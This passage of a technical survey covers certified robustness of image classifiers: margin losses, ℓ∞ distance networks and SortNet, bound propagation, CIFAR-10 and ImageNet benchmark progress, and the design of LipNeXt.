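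½ · ‖W₁W₀‖ + ½ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖,

which is never larger than the product bound. For the earlier example of two layers that cancel each other out, where the product bound is 4 and the true constant is 1, the new bound is 2.5.

Deeper networks require computing the norms of all products of consecutive layers, and the number of these products grows with the square of the depth. Computing the norms in parallel on a graphics processor keeps the time roughly linear in depth. On the paper's CIFAR-10 network, the average class-pair bound was 11.3, compared with 23.4 for √2 times a single LipLT bound on the whole network and 139.8 for √2 times the product bound.

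Training starts with ten passes of ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, because without them the network either trained poorly or did not train at all.

### Loss or architecture?

Hu and colleagues introduced EMMA together with LiResNet, a network made of blocks that compute x + Conv(x). Each block is linear, so power iteration can measure its Lipschitz constant directly. To separate the effects of the loss and the architecture, they trained a LiResNet and a plain convolutional network, both with 12 backbone layers and 256 channels, once with EMMA and once with the TRADES-style abstain-class loss of Leino and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 and clean accuracy, in per cent.

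| Dataset | Network | Certified, abstain class | Certified, EMMA | Clean, abstain class | Clean, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 58.8 | 59.2 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| | LiResNet | 66.2 | 66.3 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 34.0 | 35.0 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| | LiResNet | 37.3 | 37.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Plain | 26.6 | 27.4 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| | LiResNet | 28.8 | 30.0 | 45.8 | 43.6 |

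(Another table in the paper lists 30.3% for the certified accuracy of LiResNet with EMMA on Tiny-ImageNet.)

On the two datasets with at least 100 classes, EMMA gained 0.5 to 1.5 points of certified accuracy but lost 2.2 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore come from trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy, which a different training radius could also have done. Hu and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that a fixed offset did worse than EMMA. They found that it underfit unless they weakened the data augmentation or reduced ε, and then it overfit.

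On CIFAR-10, LiResNet certifies 2.6 points more than the plain network when each is at its best depth, which is several times larger than EMMA's gain there. The gap is about seven points at 12 layers, but that is a poor depth for the plain network. With EMMA, the plain network certified 64.0% at 6 layers and 59.2% at 12, and failed to train at 18, whereas LiResNet rose from 65.5% to 66.6% over the same range.

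For logit annealing, the loss accounts for more of the improvement. Lai and colleagues changed LiResNet on ImageNet in three steps, and the table shows how many points each step added.

| Change, in order | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing loss | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Pooling that preserves the ℓ2 norm | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Block reflector orthogonal layers | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 |

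The loss provided more than half of the gain in certified accuracy at every radius, while the architecture provided most of the gain in clean accuracy. These shares may depend on the order of the steps. Annealing helped less on easier data. On CIFAR-10, it raised the certified accuracy of two sizes of BRONet by 0.4 to 0.8 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 0.5 to 2.0 points at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, it added about two points at every radius.

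In small orthogonal networks, annealing beat plain cross-entropy in certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 1.3 points on both CIFAR datasets and by 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. It gained between 0 and 1.1 points over the loss of Singla, Singla and Feizi in 16 comparisons across three kinds of orthogonal layer. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier loss and 0.284 with annealing. The radii varied less with annealing (variance 0.080) than with the earlier loss (0.100), but more than with cross-entropy (0.073).

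It is much less clear whether the annealing factor itself causes these gains, because the loss also adds an offset and a temperature. Comparing β = 0 with β = 5 and keeping everything else unchanged would settle this, but the sweep starts at β = 1. As β rose from 1 to 7, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% at radius 36/255 and fell from 17.2% to 16.1% at radius 108/255. Most of the advantage over plain cross-entropy could therefore come from the offset and temperature.

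The radius-maximising loss appears strongest in reported results. On CIFAR-10, it reached 74.8% clean and 64.2% certified accuracy with the same small ReLU architecture that Leino and colleagues used. Their best ReLU network reached 51.0% certified accuracy. The paper's ablation, which used one random seed per setting, shows where the difference comes from.

| Bound in training and certification | Radius term | Clean | Certified, 36/255 |
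|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound, class pairs | soft | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| LipLT, whole network | soft | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| LipLT, class pairs | soft | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| LipLT, class pairs | hard | 78.3% | 62.6% |

(The last row also uses a different weighting of the radius.)

With the ordinary product bound, the network trained with the loss certifies only 3.7 points more than Leino and colleagues' ReLU network and has lower clean accuracy. LipLT adds another 9.5 points, so the tighter bound matters much more than how the loss distributes the margin.

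The most direct evidence that surplus margin is wasteful comes from changing the threshold r₀. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5, so that images already certified at the test radius still get the extra push for margin, lowered clean accuracy by 8.0 points and certified accuracy by 3.2 points.

The weight λ is harder to set. At λ = 5, the network had 82.9% clean accuracy but zero certified accuracy, while λ = 15 gave the best result. A likely reason is that the radius term divides the margin by the Lipschitz bound, so once the bound has grown large, the term affects the logits only weakly and a small λ cannot bring the bound back down.

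On Tiny-ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy was only 18.0%, and its clean accuracy was 24.0%. The paper calls this on par with the best results, but its own comparison lists 22.4% for Leino and colleagues and 23.4% for the local bounds of Huang and colleagues, both with MinMax activations. The dataset's 200 classes form about 20,000 pairs, so this network used LipLT only up to the second-to-last layer and the product rule, which takes less computation, for the last one.

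## Can Lipschitz margins certify robustness in the ℓ∞ norm?

The certified accuracies in the last few sections are all for ℓ2 perturbations. Many benchmarks instead limit the ℓ∞ norm, usually to 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 certificate also yields an ℓ∞ certificate, because a perturbation that changes each of d input values by at most ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most √d · ε. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way, a network needs a certified ℓ2 radius of about 1.74.

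Existing ℓ2 networks rarely certify the radius of about 1.74 that the conversion requires at 8/255. Lai and colleagues found no training image with a certified radius above 1.41, so the conversion would certify none of them. It works much better at 2/255, where the required ℓ2 radius is 0.435. One 85-layer network in the comparison by Losch and colleagues certified 51.3% of test images at a slightly smaller radius, 108/255.

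Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ requires more robustness than the ℓ∞ threat does. An ℓ2 ball must have radius 1.74 to contain the perturbations that change all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, but it then also contains a change of 1.74 to a single number, which is more than the whole brightness range. The separation between classes leaves much more room in ℓ∞. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) cites figures from earlier work, according to which CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels are far enough apart for a classifier to certify all of them at about 27/255, more than three times the usual target. In ℓ2, the separation allows a radius of 2.29 for 95% of the pictures, and 1.74 is already three quarters of that.

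### Why the product of layer norms is loose

The product bound holds in any norm, so it could in principle certify a network directly in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. A row's output changes most when every input coordinate changes by the full amount allowed, each with the sign of its weight in that row. Rows with different sign patterns therefore have different worst-case perturbations, but the product bound assumes that one perturbation is the worst case for all of them, in every layer.

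The 4 × 4 matrix with rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1) has an ℓ∞ norm of 2, because the absolute values in each row sum to 2. The product bound for two such layers is therefore 4. But the matrix is its own inverse, so the two layers return the input unchanged and their true Lipschitz constant is 1. For a 64 × 64 matrix of the same kind, the norm is 8 and the two-layer bound is 64, while the true constant is still 1.

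In ℓ2, orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they preserve every vector's length. The only square matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ norm of every vector are those that reorder a vector's entries and flip some of their signs. These matrices can't combine features, so a network can't be built from them alone.

Anil and colleagues instead limited the sum of absolute values in each row of the weight matrices to 1. Their GroupSort network had 97.0% clean accuracy on handwritten digits, but its certified accuracy was 79.0% at radius 0.1 and 2.0% at radius 0.3.

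### The OR function as a test case

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that limiting the absolute row sums of the weight matrices does more harm than the looseness of the bound would suggest. Networks with absolute row sums of at most 1 and elementwise 1-Lipschitz activations have trouble with functions as simple as OR.

Suppose the input has d numbers, each 0 or 1. The all-zero input has the label "no", and the d inputs with a single 1 have the label "yes". Any two of these inputs are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier certifies every one of them at radius 0.5. For a network with limited rows, the argument goes as follows:

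1. Switching on input i changes a first-layer neuron by at most the size of its i-th weight. The weights' sizes add up to at most 1, so the d possible changes do too.
2. The activation never enlarges a change, so the total is still at most 1.
3. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such neurons, again with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. Its own d changes therefore also total at most 1, and the same holds for every later layer.
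4. At the output, at least one of the d changes is no larger than 1/d. The score has to go from negative to positive within that change, so at one of the two inputs it lies within 1/(2d) of zero.

The certified radius at that input is therefore at most 1/(2d), however large the network. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.0006, compared with the usual test radius of 0.3. The SortNet paper proves the same limit for every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as AND or a majority vote.

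The maximum of the inputs is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and it changes by 1 whichever input switches on. In ℓ2, a network can compute the larger of two numbers a and b with layers of norm 1. It computes (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2, then adds them and divides by √2. The corresponding network in ℓ∞ computes (a + b)/2 and |a − b|/2 and adds them, but the addition has norm 2.

These limits apply to a worst-case dataset, OR, which real images need not resemble. The paper suggests that images of digits may resemble it, since nearly all their pixels are black or white. It also notes that the limit might not apply to ordinary networks if their Lipschitz constants were bounded more tightly than by the layer-by-layer product.

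The theorem doesn't cover GroupSort networks, because sorting compares numbers with each other. In practice these networks sort numbers in pairs, and the paper proves that such a network needs more than ten layers to approximate the maximum of 784 inputs. Earlier work had used at most four layers because deeper networks were hard to train. This lack of depth is a plausible reason for the 2.0%.

### Neurons that measure distance

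A year earlier, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, had replaced the usual weighted sum altogether. Their neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance from its input x to a learned point w and adds a learned number b:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

By the triangle inequality, moving x to x′ changes its distance to any fixed point by at most ‖x − x′‖∞, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ norm of a layer's change is the largest change in any one output, so a layer of these neurons is also 1-Lipschitz, however many it has. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, with no constraint on w and b. This works only in ℓ∞, because in ℓ2 each of n distance neurons may change by the full amount at once, so the layer can stretch distances by up to √n.

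With L = 1, the certified ℓ∞ radius is M/2, because any two logits can each move by up to ‖δ‖∞. Certifying a radius of 8/255 therefore requires a margin of 16/255.

The paper proves that distance networks with layers only two neurons wider than the input can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ to any accuracy on a bounded domain. The construction places a grid of points z over the domain and builds a pyramid at each one, f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞, whose peak touches the target function f. No pyramid rises above f, because f can't fall faster than the pyramid does. If the grid is fine enough, the highest pyramid at any x is at or just below f(x). Each layer uses d neurons to copy the d-dimensional input, one to compute the next pyramid, and one to keep the highest value so far. A distance neuron can copy an input coordinate if its learned point is so far away in that coordinate that the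 gap there is always the largest.

The number of pyramids grows exponentially with d, so for images the theorem shows only that suitable networks exist. The *Boosting* paper gives a smaller construction for classification. If any two training images with different labels are more than 2r apart, a two-layer distance network with one hidden neuron per training image certifies all of them at radius r. The network stores the training set and scores each class by the negative distance from the input to the nearest training image in that class. Like the Voronoi construction of Leino and colleagues, it is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may do poorly on new images.

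### Training with ℓp distances

The distance neuron depends only on the coordinate with the largest gap |x_i − w_i|, so each image gives a gradient to only one of the neuron's weights. For a neuron that takes input from a hidden layer of 5,120 neurons, that is one weight in 5,120. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that training directly from a random start updated less than 1% of the parameters in one pass through the data.

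The remedy is to start training with ℓp distances. At p = 8, a coordinate whose gap is 90% of the largest gets about 48% (0.9⁷) as much gradient as the coordinate with the largest gap. Training holds p at 8 for a while, raises it exponentially to 1,000 and finishes with the true ℓ∞ distance. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this method raised certified accuracy from 7.0% to 32.6% and clean accuracy from 28.2% to 55.6%.

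Other standard techniques also needed changes. Batch normalisation rescales features, which would alter the Lipschitz constant, so the network only subtracts the mean. Ordinary weight decay lowered certified accuracy by almost four points, while a version matched to the current p raised it slightly, to 33.3%. Adding a small conventional network on top of the distance layers raised certified accuracy to 35.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.8% to 50.8%, and certifying the added layers required interval bound propagation.

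### Cross-entropy first, hinge later

The first distance networks used a hinge loss with a required margin of 80/255, five times what the certificate needs. The *Boosting* paper found that only 1.62% of the training images reached that margin, and fewer than 2.5% did after 4,000 epochs. Because nearly all images fell short, training maximised the average margin regardless of the radius, as the Kantorovich-Rubinstein objective does. Lowering the required margin did not help, and even certified accuracy on the training images fell.

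The ℓp distances were the cause, because a layer of ℓp-distance neurons with d inputs has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of up to d^(1/p), and the constants of successive layers multiply. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network at p = 8, the product is about 568. A margin of 80/255 then guarantees a radius of only 0.07/255, so the hinge loss stops increasing the margins of images that are still very close to the decision boundary. As p rises during training, the constant shrinks towards 1 and the margins collapse, and by then the gradients are too sparse to restore them.

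The replacement loss changes during training:

loss = λ · CE(softmax(s · F), y) + min(1, max(0, 1 − M/θ)).

CE is the cross-entropy, M the margin of the true class (negative if the prediction is wrong), and θ the required margin. The learned scale s acts as an inverse temperature, which is needed because a distance network has no weights that could scale its logits. Cross-entropy keeps enlarging the margin at any Lipschitz constant, so it dominates early in training. As p grows, λ decays towards zero, leaving only the clipped hinge. The hinge equals 1 for every misclassified image, so it gives no gradient on images the network is unlikely to get right this late in training and acts only on those it already classifies correctly.

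With the same architecture, certified accuracy rose from 50.9% to 54.1% at 2/255, from 33.3% to 40.1% at 8/255 and from 19.3% to 29.0% at 16/255. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points at 8/255. The result doesn't depend on careful tuning, since certified accuracy at 8/255 stayed above 39% for all 20 tested schedules of λ and for any θ between five and eight times the radius.

### SortNet

A distance neuron uses only the largest gap, while SortNet, from the 2022 paper, uses all of them. Each SortNet neuron adds its own learned offsets to the inputs, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list. The k-th largest of a list of numbers is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, so the neuron is also 1-Lipschitz. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives the distance neuron.

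Sorting thousands of numbers for every neuron would take too long in training. The practical version fixes the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, with ρ below 1. For non-negative inputs, the weighted sum then equals the average maximum after randomly keeping each number with probability 1 − ρ and setting the others to zero. With ρ = 0.5 and the numbers 3, 2 and 1, both equal 2.125. Training can therefore use one random draw and a maximum instead of a sort.

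### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and larger datasets

The table compares these networks with other methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. CROWN-IBP adds tighter linear bounds to interval bound propagation during training. COLT, from 2020, trains on attacks inside the bounded region and certifies with an exact solver. Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee, and its natural norm is also ℓ2. The theoretical limit on the ℓ∞ radius it can certify shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 this is 4.6/255, up to a constant factor.

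| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation (2021) | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | 71.5 / 54.0 | 46.0 / 33.1 |
| COLT | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 |
| Randomized smoothing (2020) | 78.8 / 62.6 | 52.3 / 25.2 |
| Distance network, hinge loss | 60.3 / 50.9 | 56.8 / 33.3 |
| Distance network, new loss | 60.6 / 54.1 | 54.3 / 40.1 |
| SortNet | 66.0 / 56.7 | 54.8 / 40.4 |
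| SortNet with a small conventional network on top | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.1 / 40.0 |

At 8/255, SortNet certifies over five points more than the best bound-propagation method in the table and has higher clean accuracy than any of them. Its 0.3-point lead over the distance network with the new loss is within sampling error. At 2/255, COLT certifies 3.6 points more than the best SortNet and has almost 11 points more clean accuracy. The ℓ2 network that certified 51.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which implies an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255, is less than six points behind SortNet, although it was not trained for ℓ∞.

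SortNet's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack is 41.5% at 8/255 and 57.0% at 2/255, about one point or less above its certified accuracy, so the certificate misses very little of its robustness. Tighter Lipschitz bounds would barely raise SortNet's certified accuracy, unlike that of the ℓ2 networks, where the gap was often ten points or more. SortNet can improve only by classifying more images correctly and with larger margins.

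For 64 × 64 images, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 1/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, SortNet with a conventional network on top certified 18.2% with 25.7% clean accuracy, while interval bound propagation certified 17.6%. On ImageNet reduced to the same size, with 1,000 classes, SortNet with a conventional network on top certified 9.5% with 14.8% clean accuracy, while CROWN-IBP certified 8.7% with 16.2% clean accuracy. A distance network trained with the new loss certified only 11.0% of Tiny-ImageNet, less than the 16.3% for the older distance network with a conventional network on top.

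### Bound propagation in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent bound-propagation methods mix an attack with interval bounds in the training loss, as COLT had begun to do, and then certify with a complete verifier. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several of these methods automatically with equal search budgets and compared their full trade-off curves between clean and certified accuracy. Most methods had been under-tuned and did better than their published results, but the combined curves showed much less progress in recent years than earlier papers had claimed, especially at larger radii.

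At 8/255, bound propagation was more than five points behind SortNet in the earlier figures, and slow progress at large radii suggests that it may not have closed the whole gap. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) describes networks trained with such mixed losses as the state of the art in ℓ∞, and considers Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing most effective in ℓ2. De Palma's method trains a certifiable network to match the internal features of a network trained on attacks. This improves both clean and certified accuracy, but clean accuracy remains lower than that of the attack-trained network.

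At 2/255, bound propagation does better, as it already did in 2020. SortNet had a small lead on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet in 2022, but that lead has probably disappeared, because those tests also use a small radius, where the newer methods have improved most.

The *Boosting* paper predicts that distance networks will do best at large radii, because small radii make little use of the Lipschitz property while the problems of training and generalisation remain. Architecture probably matters too. Distance networks and SortNets are fully connected, so they lack the built-in assumption of competing convolutional networks that neighbouring pixels are related. The SortNet paper left a convolutional version to future work.

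## How far has certified accuracy risen on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet?

Between 2021 and early 2026, the best ℓ2 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 rose from about 61% to 73% for networks trained only on the original images. Adding generated images to the training set raises it to almost 82%. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at the same radius is 41%.

The table lists the main steps on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent, using figures that Lai et al. and Hu et al. collected. Cayley, SOC, CPL, LOT, AOL and SLL are different ways to build 1-Lipschitz layers.

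| Network | Year | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21M | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 2022 | 27M | no | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT | 2022 | 18M | no | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| CPL | 2022 | 236M | no | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 2022 | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SOC, improved | 2022 | 40M | no | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 38.1 |
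| SLL | 2023 | 236M | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83M | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83M | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
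| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated training images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 had risen about five points by the time of the improved SOC network, which Hu and colleagues omit from their table. LiResNet added another three points. BRONet and the smaller LipNeXt then gained less than a point each, which is within the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set. The larger LipNeXt, with four times the parameters of the smaller one, gained two more points. Size alone doesn't explain its lead, since CPL and SLL have almost as many parameters and their certified accuracy is about nine points lower.

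Some of the older figures are uncertain. Leino and colleagues listed 59.1% for the Cayley method in 2021, two points lower than the figure in later tables. The higher figure may come from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL and retrained the largest Cayley network for comparison. The LiResNet row without generated images also comes from Lai and colleagues.

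The ranking changes at a radius of 108/255. AOL certifies 49.0% and SLL 47.1%, more than any later network trained without generated images, but their clean accuracy is 8 to 13 points below that of the networks since LiResNet. Prach and Lampert trained AOL for a radius of 1, and their experiments suggest that the advantage comes more from this loss setting than from the layer. AOL's lead over SLL is also doubtful, because Losch and colleagues list an SLL network with the same clean accuracy that certifies 51.3%.

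The larger LipNeXt certifies fewer images than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues also found that certified accuracy fell when they scaled up further, while clean accuracy kept rising. They attribute this to overfitting on a small training set, and added generated images to counter it.

Training with generated images raises certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 8.3 points for LiResNet, 7.7 for BRONet and 6.0 for the 256M LipNeXt. For LiResNet and BRONet, Lai and colleagues used four million generated images, compared with 50,000 originals. The gain is about as large as the improvement from SLL to the larger LipNeXt, so comparing a network trained with generated images to one trained without them mostly reflects the extra data. With generated images, LipNeXt also overtakes AOL and SLL at every radius.

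The 512M LipNeXt is the only network here whose clean accuracy reaches that of a modest-sized conventional classifier. Its CIFAR-100 results look odd. Accuracy falls from 63.6% clean to a certified 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3% at the three radii, a loss of 8 points on the first step and 16 on the second. Other networks in the same comparison lose a fairly even 10 to 13 points at each step. The 55.2% figure may be a misprint, and the evaluation should be rerun before anyone relies on it.

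### Results since LipNeXt

Brau and colleagues (October 2026) cite LipNeXt and mention no higher certified accuracy. A July 2026 result from *LiST*, by Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, is well below the record but shows how much certified accuracy depends on the training settings. They trained the same Lipschitz-constrained ResNet-18 at several fixed values of the constant L. A larger L has the same effect on the loss as a lower temperature.

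| Setting | Clean | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset of 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% |

LiST chooses L automatically. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature at which the softmax probabilities best match how often the network is right on held-out pictures, and divides L by that temperature. An overconfident network therefore gets a smaller L. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, L settled at nearly the same value, about 35 with no offset. LiST aims for trustworthy probabilities, and the L that gives them isn't the one that certifies the most pictures. With an offset, the method does slightly better than the best fixed L in the table but falls ten points short of the larger LipNeXt.

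### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each of the two usual radii, 36/255 and 1, and set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Each pair of figures is clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
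| LiResNet, enlarged | 83M | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | not reported |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

(Lai and colleagues give 35.3% for a LiResNet with 98M parameters, so nearly doubling its size made almost no difference.)

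Hu and colleagues report a three-point lead for LipNeXt in certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Their table also includes BRONet trained with generated images, which is only half a point behind and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The half-point gap is within the sampling error of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer in clean accuracy, and the comparison doesn't include a LipNeXt model trained on ImageNet with generated images.

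At radius 1, certified accuracy rose from 14.2% to 22.4%, but some of that gain probably reflects a weak baseline. The only earlier network in the comparison is a LiResNet one fortieth the size, with 18.8% clean accuracy. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 41.0% clean accuracy when trained for radius 1, 16 points lower than when trained for 36/255.

### What LipNeXt changed

Earlier orthogonal networks compute their weights from free parameters at every training step, and their convolutions often need Fourier transforms. LipNeXt drops both. It updates orthogonal matrices directly, and it replaces convolutions with an operation that has no weights. One block does the following to a picture with C channels at each position:

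1. It adds a learned number to every channel at each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal C × C matrix R.
3. It moves one sixteenth of the channels one position up, another sixteenth down, and the same to the left and right. The other three quarters stay where they are.
4. It multiplies by Rᵀ, which undoes step 2 except for the effect of the shift, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and adds a learned offset.
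5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest alone.

None of these steps can move two inputs further apart, so the block is 1-Lipschitz. After the last block, the network computes the ℓ2 norm of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

The activation in step 5 generalises MinMax, because rotating a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back sorts the pair. With absolute values on half the channels, the two activations are therefore equally expressive, and in the experiments they reached certified accuracies of 72.9% and 72.7% on CIFAR-10.

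Hu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this change. They argue that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the picture's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. Their proof derives two conditions, that the squared entries sum to 1 and that the entries sum to 1 or −1, and concludes that only one entry can be non-zero. This doesn't follow, because the entries 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also meet both conditions.

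The result still holds for filters that are small compared with the picture. A distance-preserving filter must be at right angles to every shifted copy of itself. If it had two or more non-zero entries, we could shift a copy so that its first non-zero entry (in reading order) landed on the original's last one. No other non-zero entries would overlap, so the dot product would not be zero, which is a contradiction. The theorem fails for filters as wide as the picture. For example, on a row of three pixels, the filter (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves every distance.

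Removing the shift lowered the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel instead of a quarter of them lowered it to 67.4%. Removing the learned positions, changing the share of absolute values, or dropping either of two stabilising steps in the weight updates lowered it by at most 1.1 points, which is too little to distinguish from sampling error.

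Each update takes little computation because training steps are small, so the truncated series for the matrix exponential usually needs only two to four terms beyond the identity. This adds at most five matrix multiplications. LipNeXt also trains in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed at that precision and BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers. On eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has a twelfth as many parameters.

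### Width and depth

Hu and colleagues tested scaling on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at radius 1. Each block contains two C × C matrices, so doubling the depth or multiplying the width C by √2 doubles the parameter count. Each pair below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Parameters | 32 blocks, growing width | Result | Width 2,048, growing depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
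| 64M | 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 |
| 128M | 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256M | 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512M | 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 |

Each doubling of the parameter count by widening the network added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helped up to 32 blocks, but going to 64 added only 0.7 points and going to 128 added nothing. On the full dataset, widening the network from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255.

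A third experiment varied the network's shape at a fixed size of one billion parameters. Certified accuracy peaked at 30.0% with 32 blocks, and the other shapes reached between 28.6% and 29.6%. These differences are too small to establish a best depth, because the same network, with 128 blocks of width 2,048, reached 26.8% in one experiment and 28.9% in another.

Larger networks don't always have higher certified accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 32.0%.

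### The layers under equal conditions

The networks in the CIFAR-10 table differ in size, loss, training data and computing time, so their order says little about which layer is best. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions for a related reason, that the right choice depends on the memory, the computing budget, the architecture and the target radius. They refer readers to Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, who tested seven layers inside the same convolutional network. AOL rescales the columns of a matrix. The other six work as follows:

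- Cayley starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one with Aᵀ = −A, and computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is orthogonal.
- SOC uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution, approximated by 5 terms of a series in training and 12 in testing.
- LOT turns any matrix V into V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), and finds the inverse square root by ten steps of Newton's method.
- BCOP assembles the filter from several small orthogonal matrices.
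- CPL computes x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b), where σ is ReLU.
- SLL has the same form as CPL but replaces the factor 1/‖W‖² with AOL's column-by-column scaling.

CPL is 1-Lipschitz because the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The layer's derivative is the identity minus 2/‖W‖² times a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖W‖². The derivative's eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1.

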